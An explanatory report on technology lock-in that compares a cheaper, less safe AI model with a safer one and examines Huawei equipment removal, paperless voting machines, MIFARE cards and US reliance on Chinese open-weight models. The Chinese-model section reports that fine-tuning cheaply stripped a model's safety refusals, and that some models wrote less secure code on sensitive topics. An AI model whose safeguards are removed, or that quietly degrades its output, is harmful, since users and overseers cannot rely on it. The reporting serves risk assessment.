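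NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry publication, agrees that light water was not an obvious choice and that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate at first. It cites Cowan's study to explain why light water won, so it offers little independent support on that point.

The weak part of Cowan's case is the claim that another design would have been better. Cowan gives scientific and engineering reasons for this, but nobody can check the claim because no other design has received as much money or been used as much. The evidence that an early military choice influenced later civilian ones is stronger.

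### How common harmful lock-in is

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices often have lasting effects. Many of these effects are harmless, and others are mistakes that nobody could have foreseen. They argue that to show a market has failed, one has to find a better outcome that people knew about and could have reached at a reasonable cost. They found no proven case of such a failure in private markets.

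They also think Arthur's second example leaves out what people would do to avoid the bad result. If users know how the payoffs grow and expect more than 30 people to adopt, they will choose B from the start. People bought CD players in the 1980s because they could see that the market was moving to CDs. If somebody owns B, they can also sell it below cost to early users and raise the price later. The owner of A can do the same, but B will eventually be worth more, so its owner can afford larger discounts.

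The best-known example that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued that typists were stuck with it although a rival layout, named after August Dvorak, was much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found that Dvorak himself had supervised a navy study that favored his keyboard, and that other studies showed little or no advantage. They also point out that Sony's Betamax video recorders had a two-year lead over VHS and still lost, because VHS tapes could hold a whole film or football game.

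Britain's small coal wagons are a better candidate for harmful lock-in. Puffert cites estimates by Scott that replacing them with larger, modern, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But many of the small wagons belonged to mines and other businesses, and the railways had to carry them or compensate their owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone. Van Vleck argued that small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalized both the mines and the railways. But nobody has worked out whether the savings would have justified changing the ownership rules sooner.

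Liebowitz and Margolis make a good case that an early lead often doesn't last. Their argument is weaker for AI safeguards, because B's owner can afford early discounts only if later customers will pay for B's advantages. If B's main advantage is that it makes strangers safer, customers may never pay for it. Liebowitz and Margolis are also less confident about choices made outside markets, and governments made many of the important decisions about reactors.

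A firm that would have to pay $3 million to leave C has a problem even if economists consider the market outcome efficient.

### Five years with model C

In the worked example, C costs the firm $2.0 million a year and G costs $2.3 million, including expected losses. Over five years, without discounting later costs, C costs $10.0 million and G costs $11.5 million. Suppose the price of running C doubles after the first year, from $0.8 million to $1.6 million a year.

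| Plan | Five-year cost if C's price doubles, $ million |
|---|---|
| G throughout | 11.5 |
| C throughout | 2.0 + 4 × 2.8 = 13.2 |
| C for one year, then G | 2.0 + 4 × 2.3 = 11.2, plus the switching cost |

If switching costs less than $0.3 million, the firm still does better than if it had bought G at the start. If switching costs between $0.3 million and $2.0 million, the firm should switch, but it would have done better to buy G at the start. Above $2.0 million, the firm should stay with C, and it ends up paying $1.7 million more than if it had chosen G.

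C's developer can take advantage of this. With four years left and a switching cost of S, the firm will tolerate a yearly price increase of up to

$0.3 million + S ÷ 4

If S is $2.0 million, the developer can add $0.8 million a year, which is exactly the doubling in the example.

The firm should consider the cost of switching before it buys. If switching is free, C is the better choice no matter how likely the price is to double. If switching costs $2.0 million or more, C is better only if the chance of a doubling is below about 47%. Liebowitz and Margolis would add that a buyer who foresees the problem can ask for a price guarantee while the developers are still competing for its business.

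A price guarantee won't help if the firm has to leave C for a reason other than price. A government might ban C on security grounds, as some governments did with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the firm would then have to pay the switching cost however high it was.

### Paying to keep a choice open

When a choice is hard to reverse and better information is coming, it can be worth giving something up to stay flexible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea for environmental decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest whose owner could clear it for farming. The owner knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. The owner can't undo clearing the forest, but can wait to find out more before deciding.

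The expected gain from being able to decide after the information arrives is called quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that it equals

the expected value of the best choice once the facts are known − the value of the choice that looks best now

The value of the option to switch is never negative, because the owner can always ignore new information. It doesn't depend on the owner being risk-averse. But it is zero if the owner will learn nothing new or can't act on what they learn.

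The same calculation applies to the firm. Suppose there is an 80% probability that C's yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 2,000, the same as G's, and a 20% probability that it is 1 in 125. The average is still 1 in 500. C then costs either $1.7 million or $3.2 million a year, and the firm finds out which after one year.

| C's chance of disaster | Probability | Four more years of C, $ million | Four years of G, $ million |
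|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 80% | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 125 | 20% | 12.8 | 9.2 |

If the firm has to keep C, the last four years cost $8.0 million on average. If it can leave for free, it keeps C in the good case and moves to G in the bad one, which costs

0.8 × 6.8 + 0.2 × 9.2 = $7.28 million

Being able to switch at no cost is therefore worth $0.72 million. A switching cost of $1.0 million reduces that value to $0.52 million, and a cost of $3.6 million or more reduces it to zero.

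Based on these figures, the firm should pay up to $0.72 million for a contract and software that let it leave C for free, if it would otherwise be unable to leave. If it could already leave for $1.0 million, it should pay only up to $0.2 million.

These amounts depend heavily on the probability that C is dangerous, which is a guess. At 5% instead of 20%, free exit would be worth only $0.18 million. Better estimates of the ordinary costs may matter more. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value had much less effect on the decision than questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

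### Trying the less safe model

Cheap exit also makes it easier to justify a trial of a less safe model. Suppose the firm is more worried about C and thinks there is a 50% probability that its chance of disaster is 1 in 125. C then costs $2.45 million a year on average, or $12.25 million over five years. A firm that had to commit itself now should buy G for $11.5 million. But if it can try C for a year and then leave for free, the expected cost is

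2.45 + 0.5 × 6.8 + 0.5 × 9.2 = $10.45 million

The trial is worthwhile as long as switching to G would cost less than $2.1 million.

But the disaster could happen during the trial. In this example, the chance of it happening in the first year is about 1 in 235 with C, compared with 1 in 2,000 with G. The firm can stop using C afterwards, but it can't get the stolen records back. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where waiting for better science may avoid unnecessary spending, but the damage can grow in the meantime.

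The $10.45 million includes the firm's own expected loss from a disaster in the trial year, but not the $300 million of damage to outsiders. With that damage included, the trial costs $12.33 million and five years of G cost $12.25 million, so the trial is no longer worthwhile even if exit is free. A firm with a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would have ruled out the trial from the start.

The firm may also learn very little about disasters from a trial. Even if C has a 1 in 125 chance of disaster a year, the chance of a year without a disaster is more than 99%. After such a year, the probability that C is the dangerous kind falls only from 50% to 49.8%. The firm has to learn from other evidence, such as staged attacks, near misses and incidents at other companies.

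The firm can get much of that evidence without giving C its real letters. If the same information will arrive anyway, the firm can use G for the first year and move to C only if C proves safe. If switching is free, this costs $10.3 million on average, less than the trial, and avoids C's extra risk in the first year. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's original advice, which was generally to restrict the harmful activity somewhat while the uncertainty lasts.

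But not every buyer can wait for others to go first. Liebowitz and Margolis notice the same difficulty in Arthur's second example, where everybody wants to be last if early users get the least and later users benefit from their experience.

A firm that does go first can again restrict C to a tenth of the customer records, this time only during the trial, which lowers the expected five-year cost to about $9.7 million. Testers can still attack the restricted agent as hard as they like. The firm should give C the remaining records only if C withstands those attacks.

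## Past technologies chosen for price and hard to replace

The worked example uses invented switching costs, but phone companies, election offices and transport operators have paid real ones. They bought technology that saved them money or trouble, and later had to decide whether to remove it for security reasons.

### Chinese equipment in small American networks

Pine Belt, a family-owned phone company in rural Alabama, asked five suppliers for quotes when it rebuilt its mobile network. Its president, Nettles (2019), told Congress in *Legislating to Secure America's Wireless Future* that the bid from ZTE, a Chinese manufacturer, was 25% below the next lowest and about a third of the highest. TelecomLead's *Rural operators seek cheap network gear from Ericsson and Nokia* cites an analyst's estimate that ZTE and its larger Chinese rival Huawei generally charged 30% to 50% less than other suppliers.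 The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), thought Chinese government subsidies probably explained the low prices.

Buyers had some warning. In 2012 a congressional report alleged that the Chinese government could force Huawei to use its knowledge of its own equipment to spy or launch cyberattacks, which Huawei denied. Large carriers such as AT&T avoided its equipment, but many small ones kept buying it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *In U.S. Brawl With Huawei, Rural Cable Firms Are an Unlikely Loser* (2018). One company in Pennsylvania bought several hundred thousand dollars' worth of Huawei equipment in 2014. Pine Belt installed its ZTE network between 2014 and 2017.

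Nettles said the vulnerabilities were unknown when his company bought the equipment. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) rejects a similar claim by other carriers, because members of Congress had publicly raised concerns about both manufacturers by 2010. Pine Belt could have known that the manufacturers were under general suspicion, but nobody had shown it a specific flaw in the equipment, and no rule prohibited the purchase.

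The carriers chose their own suppliers, but federal policy pushed them toward the cheapest. Pine Belt paid for its network partly with a subsidy that the FCC awarded by auction to the carriers that could cover the most miles of road for the least money. Nettles called the choice of ZTE a "no-brainer". The auction didn't exclude any supplier or offer more money for a safer one, even though another part of the government was warning about the equipment.

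The feared harms were spying and sabotage, and much of the danger was to people who had no part in buying the equipment. Liz Cheney, then a member of Congress, worried about troops at rural military bases. According to a 2022 CNN report, an FBI investigation found that Huawei equipment near bases in the Midwest could intercept and disrupt military communications, including those of the nuclear forces. It was unclear whether anyone had used it that way.

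The best public evidence about the equipment itself comes from Britain. Since 2010 Huawei has paid for a center there where security-cleared staff examine its products. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. According to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, one flaw was "of national significance", but Huawei fixed it before anyone could exploit it. British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

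Careless programming is dangerous in a phone network, but it is different from sabotage, for which the public evidence is disputed. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that a Huawei software update had carried malicious code into an Australian network about a decade earlier. Huawei denied it. The lack of public proof doesn't rule out sabotage, since intelligence agencies keep much of what they know secret and an attacker might save hidden access for a war.

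### Removing the equipment

Congress set up a program in 2020 to pay small carriers to remove and replace Huawei and ZTE network equipment. The estimated cost rose about fivefold in three years.

| Year | Estimate, $ billion | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.8 to 1.0 | New equipment for rural carriers, according to their trade group |
| 2019 | 0.96 | An FCC rule against spending subsidies on the equipment |
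| 2020 | 1.84 | Carriers that answered an FCC survey |
| 2022 | 4.98 | Costs the FCC approved for the removal program |

Some of the increase reflects wider coverage. Law Street Media's *FCC Analyzes Cost of Removing Huawei and ZTE from US Networks* notes that some carriers may not have taken part in the survey behind the $1.84 billion figure, and Congress later opened the program to larger companies. The early estimates were also based on very little data. For the $0.96 billion figure, the FCC took the median of estimates from seven carriers and reduced it by 10% to 20%, because it assumed that carriers with high costs had the most reason to submit estimates.

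Congress provided only $1.9 billion at first, which left a gap of $3.08 billion. The FCC borrowed the rest from the Treasury in March 2025, after Congress authorized it. That covered all the approved costs of the smaller carriers, but only about 30% of the approved costs of Level 3, a larger company.

Most carriers had until May 8, 2026 to finish. By mid-June, carriers had certified the work as complete for 53 of 126 projects, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That was up from the 13 reported in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the carriers that had not finished received extensions. In their latest updates, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather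 and 11% problems with permits or access to sites.

The work is slow even when money and equipment are available. Nettles estimated in *Additional Questions for the Record* (2019) that Pine Belt would need 36 to 42 months. To avoid interrupting service, a carrier has to install the new system, connect it to other networks and move its customers across before switching off the old one. Nettles called this "replace then rip". Pine Belt had already put most expansion on hold for a year while waiting to learn what the government would allow.

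Nemont, a carrier that serves rural Montana and North Dakota, estimated that replacing its network would cost about $57 million and said it would have to cut its cell sites from 161 to 55. Telecompetitor's *Huawei to FCC* reports that Nemont warned some areas would then have no mobile service, even for emergency calls. Nemont was arguing against a ban, so it had reason to stress the worst outcome.

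Replacing equipment early can cost more than its low price saved. Suppose the next-cheapest supplier would have charged Pine Belt $10 million, so that ZTE charged $7.5 million and saved it $2.5 million. Buying the $10 million network later brings total spending to $17.5 million, but only part of the second purchase is a loss, because the company would have needed new equipment eventually. Its previous network had lasted about 15 years, so if removal comes five years early, the extra cost is about a third of $10 million, or $3.3 million, which is more than the original saving. But federal money pays for the replacement, so the carrier keeps its saving and taxpayers bear most of the loss.

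In January 2020 Britain limited Huawei to 35% of the less sensitive parts of operators' 5G networks. In July it told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that the decisions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The operators had to pay, but they had seven years to remove the equipment, and some of it would wear out in that time anyway. The government changed its mind mainly because new American sanctions cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and British experts doubted that they could manage the risk from the replacement chips. A buyer can therefore lose a supplier because of a decision in a third country.

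### Whether the American removal was worth its cost

Nobody has shown that the benefits of removing the equipment exceed $4.98 billion. Huawei challenged the FCC's earlier rule against spending subsidies on its products, arguing that the agency had no hard evidence of the rule's benefits. The Fifth Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, agreed but upheld the rule because an agency may rely on benefits that are hard to measure, such as protecting national defense.

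If an attack through this equipment would do $100 billion of damage, a $4.98 billion program has to reduce the chance of one by about 5 percentage points over the equipment's remaining life to break even. At the original estimate of $0.96 billion, about 1 point would have been enough. Huawei's share of the equipment in American networks was less than 1% in 2018, which makes an attack on that scale harder to imagine, though where the equipment is may matter more than how much there is.

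Avoiding Chinese suppliers also didn't keep Chinese spies out. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several large American phone companies that had avoided Huawei, including AT&T and Verizon. The attack suggests that the government might have prevented more spying by spending the money on securing other equipment, though it doesn't show that Huawei's equipment was safe.

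A cheaper plan would have replaced only the parts that handle customers' data. Nettles thought the core of the network, which directs calls and data, was more vulnerable than the radio equipment on the towers, and that replacing only the core could take less time. Huawei wanted the FCC to judge equipment by its design and by tests instead of by its maker. The FCC answered that testing is much better at finding accidental flaws than ones a government has hidden, and that a ban on whole companies is easier to enforce. The argument about testing is strong if the fear is sabotage, but much weaker if the main problem is the careless programming that the British found.

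It may be hard to tell afterwards whether the program worked. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) criticizes it for lacking evaluation and careful tracking of funds. The FCC says less than 0.1% of payments were improper, but this figure measures whether carriers followed the spending rules, not whether the networks became safer.

### Paperless voting machines

The disputed presidential election of 2000 made Americans distrust punch-card ballots. In 2002 Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which gave states money to replace old equipment and set a 2006 deadline for meeting new standards. Many states and counties bought direct-recording electronic machines, which store votes in a computer's memory. Most printed no paper record that voters could check.

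Paperless touchscreen voting machines cost more to buy than scanners for paper ballots, because each touchscreen cost around $3,000 and a polling place needed several, while a single scanner could count everyone's ballots. The touchscreens saved money later because officials no longer had to print, store and count paper. Officials also saved roughly $500 to $1,000 per machine by leaving out a printer that would show voters a paper record. Georgia bought about 20,000 machines in 2002 for $54 million, so printers would have cost it another $10 million to $20 million, although few suppliers offered them at the time.

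State and county officials, who had federal money and little time, chose touchscreens only partly for their price. The act required each polling place to have a machine that people with disabilities could use without help, and touchscreens with audio met that requirement.

Some computer scientists had warned against paperless voting before the act passed, but detailed evidence about the machines came just after the first large purchases. In July 2003, *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, by Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, examined leaked software from Diebold, a leading manufacturer, and found that a voter with a homemade smart card could vote more than once without detection. Maryland had just agreed to buy Diebold machines for about $55 million. It ordered its own review, which found a high risk of compromise, and went ahead with the purchase after requiring some fixes.

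In 2006, Feldman, Halderman and Felten at Princeton showed that someone with about a minute alone with a Diebold voting machine could install software that moved votes from one candidate to another. The software could spread to other machines on the memory cards that election workers used. In 2007, researchers working for California broke into all three systems they tested, and the state restricted the use of those systems.

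No public evidence shows that anyone has used such an attack to change an American election. The demonstrated harm came from ordinary failures. In 2004 a machine in Carteret County, North Carolina, ran out of memory and permanently lost more than 4,400 votes. In 2006 machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no vote for Congress from about 18,000 voters in a race decided by 369 votes. Investigators found no fault in the machines, and the most likely cause was a confusing screen layout. The lack of paper ballots did harm even if the machines worked correctly, because officials could not prove that they had.

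Replacement took anywhere from two months to more than twenty years. Virginia banned its remaining paperless voting machines in September 2017, and the 22 cities and counties that still used them had new equipment by the November election. Maryland's legislature voted to switch to paper in 2007, but the state did not do so until 2016, largely because of the cost. Georgia chose a new system in July 2019 for about $107 million, and the next month a federal judge ruled that the state could not use its old machines after 2019.

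Almost a quarter of Election Day voters in 2016 used voting machines without a paper backup, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that studies elections. It expected only three states to still use them in 2024. Votebeat (2025) lists the remaining users as Louisiana and a handful of counties, most of them rural and short of money, in states such as Texas, Mississippi, Tennessee and Indiana. But Sherman (2026) mentions only Louisiana, where political infighting and complaints from bidders have delayed a replacement for years.

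Replacing the last of these voting machines would not cost much by national standards. The Brennan Center and Verified Voting, a group that tracks voting equipment, estimated the cost at about $105 million for all those still in use at the time, according to Election Law Blog. That is about 2% of the bill for the Chinese network equipment, but it falls on counties with small budgets. Some counties added printers to their old machines instead, which gives voters a paper record but leaves aging equipment in service.

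A state may later want to remove the replacement too. Georgia's current touchscreens print a paper ballot, but the scanners read a code on it that voters can't check by eye. State law called for an end to counting from these codes in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in March that voters would probably still be using the machines that November.

### The MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card made by the Dutch company NXP, formerly part of Philips. It went on sale in the mid-1990s, and people used it to open ticket gates in London, Boston and the Netherlands, as well as many office doors. NXP and its licensees had sold more than a billion of the cards by 2009.

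The MIFARE Classic card was cheap partly because its secret cipher, CRYPTO1, took up very little space on the chip. CRYPTO1 needed about 400 logic gates, the basic units of a digital circuit, while the smallest published version of AES, the public encryption standard, needed about 3,400. Buyers rarely published what they paid per card, so the exact savings are unknown.

Transport agencies and building owners chose the card, often on the advice of the companies that installed their systems. They couldn't inspect the cipher because it was secret, but they could have recognized the secrecy as a warning sign, since cryptographers had long held that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The short key was a second warning sign. It was only 48 bits long, which allows about 281 trillion possibilities, and a computer trying a billion a second would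 get through them all in a little over three days.

Nohl, Evans and colleagues showed in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008) that keeping the cipher secret gave little protection. They dissolved the plastic around a chip, polished away its layers, photographed each one under a microscope and worked out the cipher from the pattern of gates. They also found that the card's supposedly random numbers had only about 65,000 possible values and depended on how long the card had been switched on, so an attacker could make them repeat.

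A team at Radboud University in the Netherlands independently worked out how the card and reader identify each other. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (2008), Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues recovered a secret key in less than a second on an ordinary computer, using one or two exchanges with a genuine reader. With the key, an attacker could copy a card or restore its old balance after spending it. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the paper. The judge refused, reasoning that any damage would come from the chip's flaws, not the article. The next year, the group found ways to get the keys from a nearby card without a genuine reader.

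The harm depended on what else protected the system. Members of the Radboud team traveled free on the London Underground in 2008. Transport for London replied that it checked for cloned cards daily and would block any it found within 24 hours, which limits the loss on each card to a day or so of travel. Many office doors had no such check, and a copied pass looked like the real one, so a building owner might never learn that somebody had used it. Researchers and journalists demonstrated free travel and copied passes many times, but there are no reliable figures for losses to crime.

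London began issuing cards with a stronger chip within about two years, and the Netherlands followed in 2011. Neither could switch all at once, because millions of people still carried the old cards and the gates had to accept both kinds. NXP sold a card, MIFARE Plus, that worked like the old one until an operator had upgraded its readers and switched the card to AES encryption. Operators could spread the cost over several years, but the old weakness remained until the switch.

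Others waited much longer. Boston's transit authority went to court in 2008 to stop three students from presenting flaws in its fare system, which used the same chip. Fifteen years later, four teenagers showed at a hacking conference that they could still add money to its cards. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the security company Quarkslab found a hidden key in compatible cards made by Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, including a version released in 2020 as resistant to known attacks. Anyone who knew the key and had one of these cards for a few minutes could copy it. Hotels around the world were still using the cards. There is no public estimate of what it has cost to replace the original card worldwide.

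### What made replacement slow or fast

Buyers seldom replaced the technology because of a warning alone. Most acted once a government or court ordered it, they got funding, or the old equipment wore out. Virginia replaced its voting machines in two months because it had banned the old ones, suppliers already sold approved alternatives, and each polling place could switch separately. Maryland had a law but not the money, and took nine years. The American removal program finished far more projects after the FCC closed the funding gap, but then getting equipment became a bigger problem.

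The parts of a network or a fare system also have to work together while it is being replaced, as the theory of lock-in predicts. Voting machines have less of this problem, since a county can use one system in May and another in November.

In all three cases, the buyer bore only part of the risk. Pine Belt saved money on equipment that might have exposed soldiers' calls, and a landlord who bought cheap door cards risked the tenants' property. London's transport authority risked its own fare income, and it replaced the card fairly quickly. That fits the theory, but London also had more money and better engineers than most landlords, so the comparison is only suggestive.

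### Cases chosen because they went wrong

People write about these technologies because they caused trouble. They rarely write about a cheap router that worked for ten years and was then scrapped. Studying only the failures is selection bias, and it can make cheap technology look far more dangerous than it is.

Suppose 100 organizations buy a cheaper technology and 10 regret it. If researchers write about eight of the 10 failures and two of the 90 successes, 80% of the published cases are failures. A reader might then conclude that cheap purchases go wrong 80% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

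Political arguments often rely on lists of cheap technologies that proved hard to replace. In a November 2026 report that goes on to warn about Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee describe Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese drone maker DJI as one pattern, in which a cheap product spreads and then costs billions to remove. All three fit because the committees chose companies whose products the government had already decided to restrict. These examples can show that the pattern is possible, but to show that it is common, the committees would also have to count the cheap foreign products that caused no trouble.

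Some cheap choices turned out well. Counties that kept paper ballots and bought scanners usually spent less on equipment than those that bought paperless touchscreens, which counties later had to replace. They also had ballots to recount. After Georgia gave up its paperless machines, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that about 70% of American voters were using hand-marked paper ballots.

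More expensive products have flaws too. In 2011 Oswald and Paar extracted the keys from an early version of DESFire, one of NXP's stronger cards, by measuring the signals it gave off while working. The attack needed several hours with the card and about $3,000 of equipment, so the card was still much safer than a MIFARE Classic. But it would be wrong to compare the cheap card's record with a perfect alternative, or to assume that a carrier without Huawei equipment had no spies in its network.

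The bias can also run the other way, because some failures stay hidden. A building owner who never notices a copied pass will count the cheap card as a success, and a phone company that never discovers a spy will judge its own choice the same way. The 10% in the example would then be too low. Published cases alone can't show which error is larger.

A fairer test would start from purchases rather than scandals. For example, researchers could list every small American carrier that bought network equipment in 2014, then compare those that paid more for a European supplier with those that chose a cheaper one. They could measure how much each group had spent by 2026 and how many security incidents it had suffered. The study would miss undetected spying, and the groups might differ in other ways, such as wealth. But it would give the firm in the worked example an estimate of how often the cheaper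 choice turns out to be a mistake, which these three cases can't provide.

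## Dependence on cheap open-weight models

On November 20, 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American businesses that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees believe that American companies are repeating with AI the mistake made with Huawei. Their chairmen, both Republicans, argue that Washington reacted to Huawei years after the first warnings and should move faster this time.

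### Three companies

In April 2026 the committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They added the food delivery company DoorDash in July. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and attached a classified annex that outsiders can't check. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". These examples of dependence can't be used to estimate how common it is.

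Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told reporters a year earlier that Qwen was "fast and cheap". Fortune (2025) described Airbnb's agent as a combination of 13 models, some from OpenAI and Google.

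The committees worried about customers' data. Chesky replied that they were "misunderstanding" the technology and that Airbnb gave no data to Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026). The committees now accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. But Chesky overstated the protection when he added, in a longer version of the interview carried by ArcaMax, that an open-source model "does not have access to data". Alibaba has no access, but the model processes every message it answers, and a hijacked agent could send a guest's records to a criminal.

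DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It counted a family if its computing and operating costs had reached $5,000, so all 25 together may have cost as little as $125,000. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere's customers could learn this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

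Based on such cases, the chairmen predict that companies will adopt the models widely because they are cheap, then adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they are. They expect suppliers to change the terms once enough businesses rely on the models, when removing them will be slow and expensive. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### Why the models are cheap

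The committees say Chinese developers can offer low prices because state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help them sustain heavy losses. American regulators gave a similar explanation for Huawei's prices. If the subsidies ended, the developers might raise their prices.

DeepSeek's accounts only partly fit this explanation. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the company lost 715 million yuan (about $106 million) in the first seven months of 2026. But its gross margin on selling access to its models was 82.9%, so it spent about $17 to provide every $100 of access it sold. It was apparently not selling access below cost, although subsidized computing would make the margin look better. The losses must have come from other spending, such as developing new models.

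US security agencies offered another explanation in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling their American rivals' models. Distillation, or training one model on the answers of another, is a standard technique, but the agencies say these companies used proxies to get around regional restrictions and broke the American developers' terms of use. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which made their own models faster and cheaper to develop. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this.

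Distillation doesn't make a model dangerous to its users, though it may be unfair to American developers. The agencies addressed their three immediate recommendations to American AI companies, not to businesses that use Chinese models. They advised the companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The last measure could affect buyers, because a model trained on altered answers might learn their faults.

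American companies also help Chinese developers openly. According to a Forbes report cited by the committees and noted in Bot Mutiny, American data-labeling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to these developers.

### How widely companies use them

Chinese models clearly lead among open-weight models, but they look much less dominant in figures on what businesses pay for.

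| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Downloads of leading open language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion Chinese, 723 million American |
| New models adapted from them, February 2026 | 70% from Chinese models |
| Text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% by Chinese models |
| Businesses paying for platforms that serve open models, July 2026 | 6.1% of those that spend on AI |

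The first three rows come from Lambert and Brand (2026), whose *The ATOM Report* tracked about 1,500 models. The committees give a lower figure, 41% of downloads on the largest repository over a year, perhaps because they counted a different range of models. The last row comes from the payments company Ramp, as Nolan reports. Among Ramp's business customers, Anthropic had a market share of 43.5% and OpenAI had 39.7%.

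Downloads are a rough measure of use. Lambert and Brand explain that every request for a model's files counts as a download, so an automated test that fetches a model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year. A company that copies a model once and uses it to serve millions of customers adds only one. Spending figures miss much of the use of free models. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, use Chinese models but have paid the developers nothing.

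Even on cautious assumptions, these models are far more common than Huawei's equipment ever was in American networks, where its share was under 1%. But widespread use amounts to dependence only if users would find it hard to stop.

### Models under other names

The chairmen point out that a radio on a cell tower is easier to find than a model that somebody has adapted, renamed and built into another product. In this respect, the AI problem looks worse than the earlier one. Rural carriers knew which equipment came from ZTE, and the government could ask them, but programmers who bought Cursor and their employers didn't know where its model came from.

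Some companies disclose which models they build on. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters built its document-review model from a version of Qwen, and that the legal technology firm Harvey built one on Moonshot's Kimi K3. A law firm that buys Harvey's product uses a Chinese model it didn't choose, but it can find that out. Other models derived from open-weight ones are harder to trace. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a label that names the parent model, so they miss any without one.

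The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help buyers find out whether a flaw in Kimi K3 affects them. It would help less if a supplier left a model off the list.

Further training can change a model's behavior a great deal, so the committees oversimplify when they also say that each derivative carries the original model's training and behavior. In one test they cite, reducing the refusal rate of a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. A derivative may be safer or more dangerous than its parent, so a buyer has to test the derivative itself.

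### Behavior that tests may miss

Testing may not find every problem. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. An ordinary coding test would probably never mention those subjects.

Rare accidental faults are also easy to miss in testing. If a model leaks a customer's details in 1 of every 100,000 exchanges, a test of 10,000 exchanges would miss the fault about 90% of the time, but at Airbnb's volume the model would leak details on most days.

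The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models spreads such vulnerabilities "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Products built on the same model may share its flaws, so finding one flaw could help an attacker target all of them. This is a good reason to avoid relying on any single popular model, whether Chinese or American.

The fear of deliberate sabotage is more specific to China. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026) says that companies are importing "an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". The less secure code is consistent with sabotage, but it could also be an accidental result of training a model to avoid certain subjects. The committees note that a Chinese military tender required DeepSeek's model. This shows that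 the military finds the model useful, but it doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the copies Americans use.

### When the supplier changes the terms

The committees report that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) also thinks the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

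IANS explains that a company that has already downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. But the company would gradually fall behind competitors with better models. That would matter a great deal to Cursor, which sells coding ability, but less to Airbnb, since a model that summarizes support calls well today will still do so in three years.

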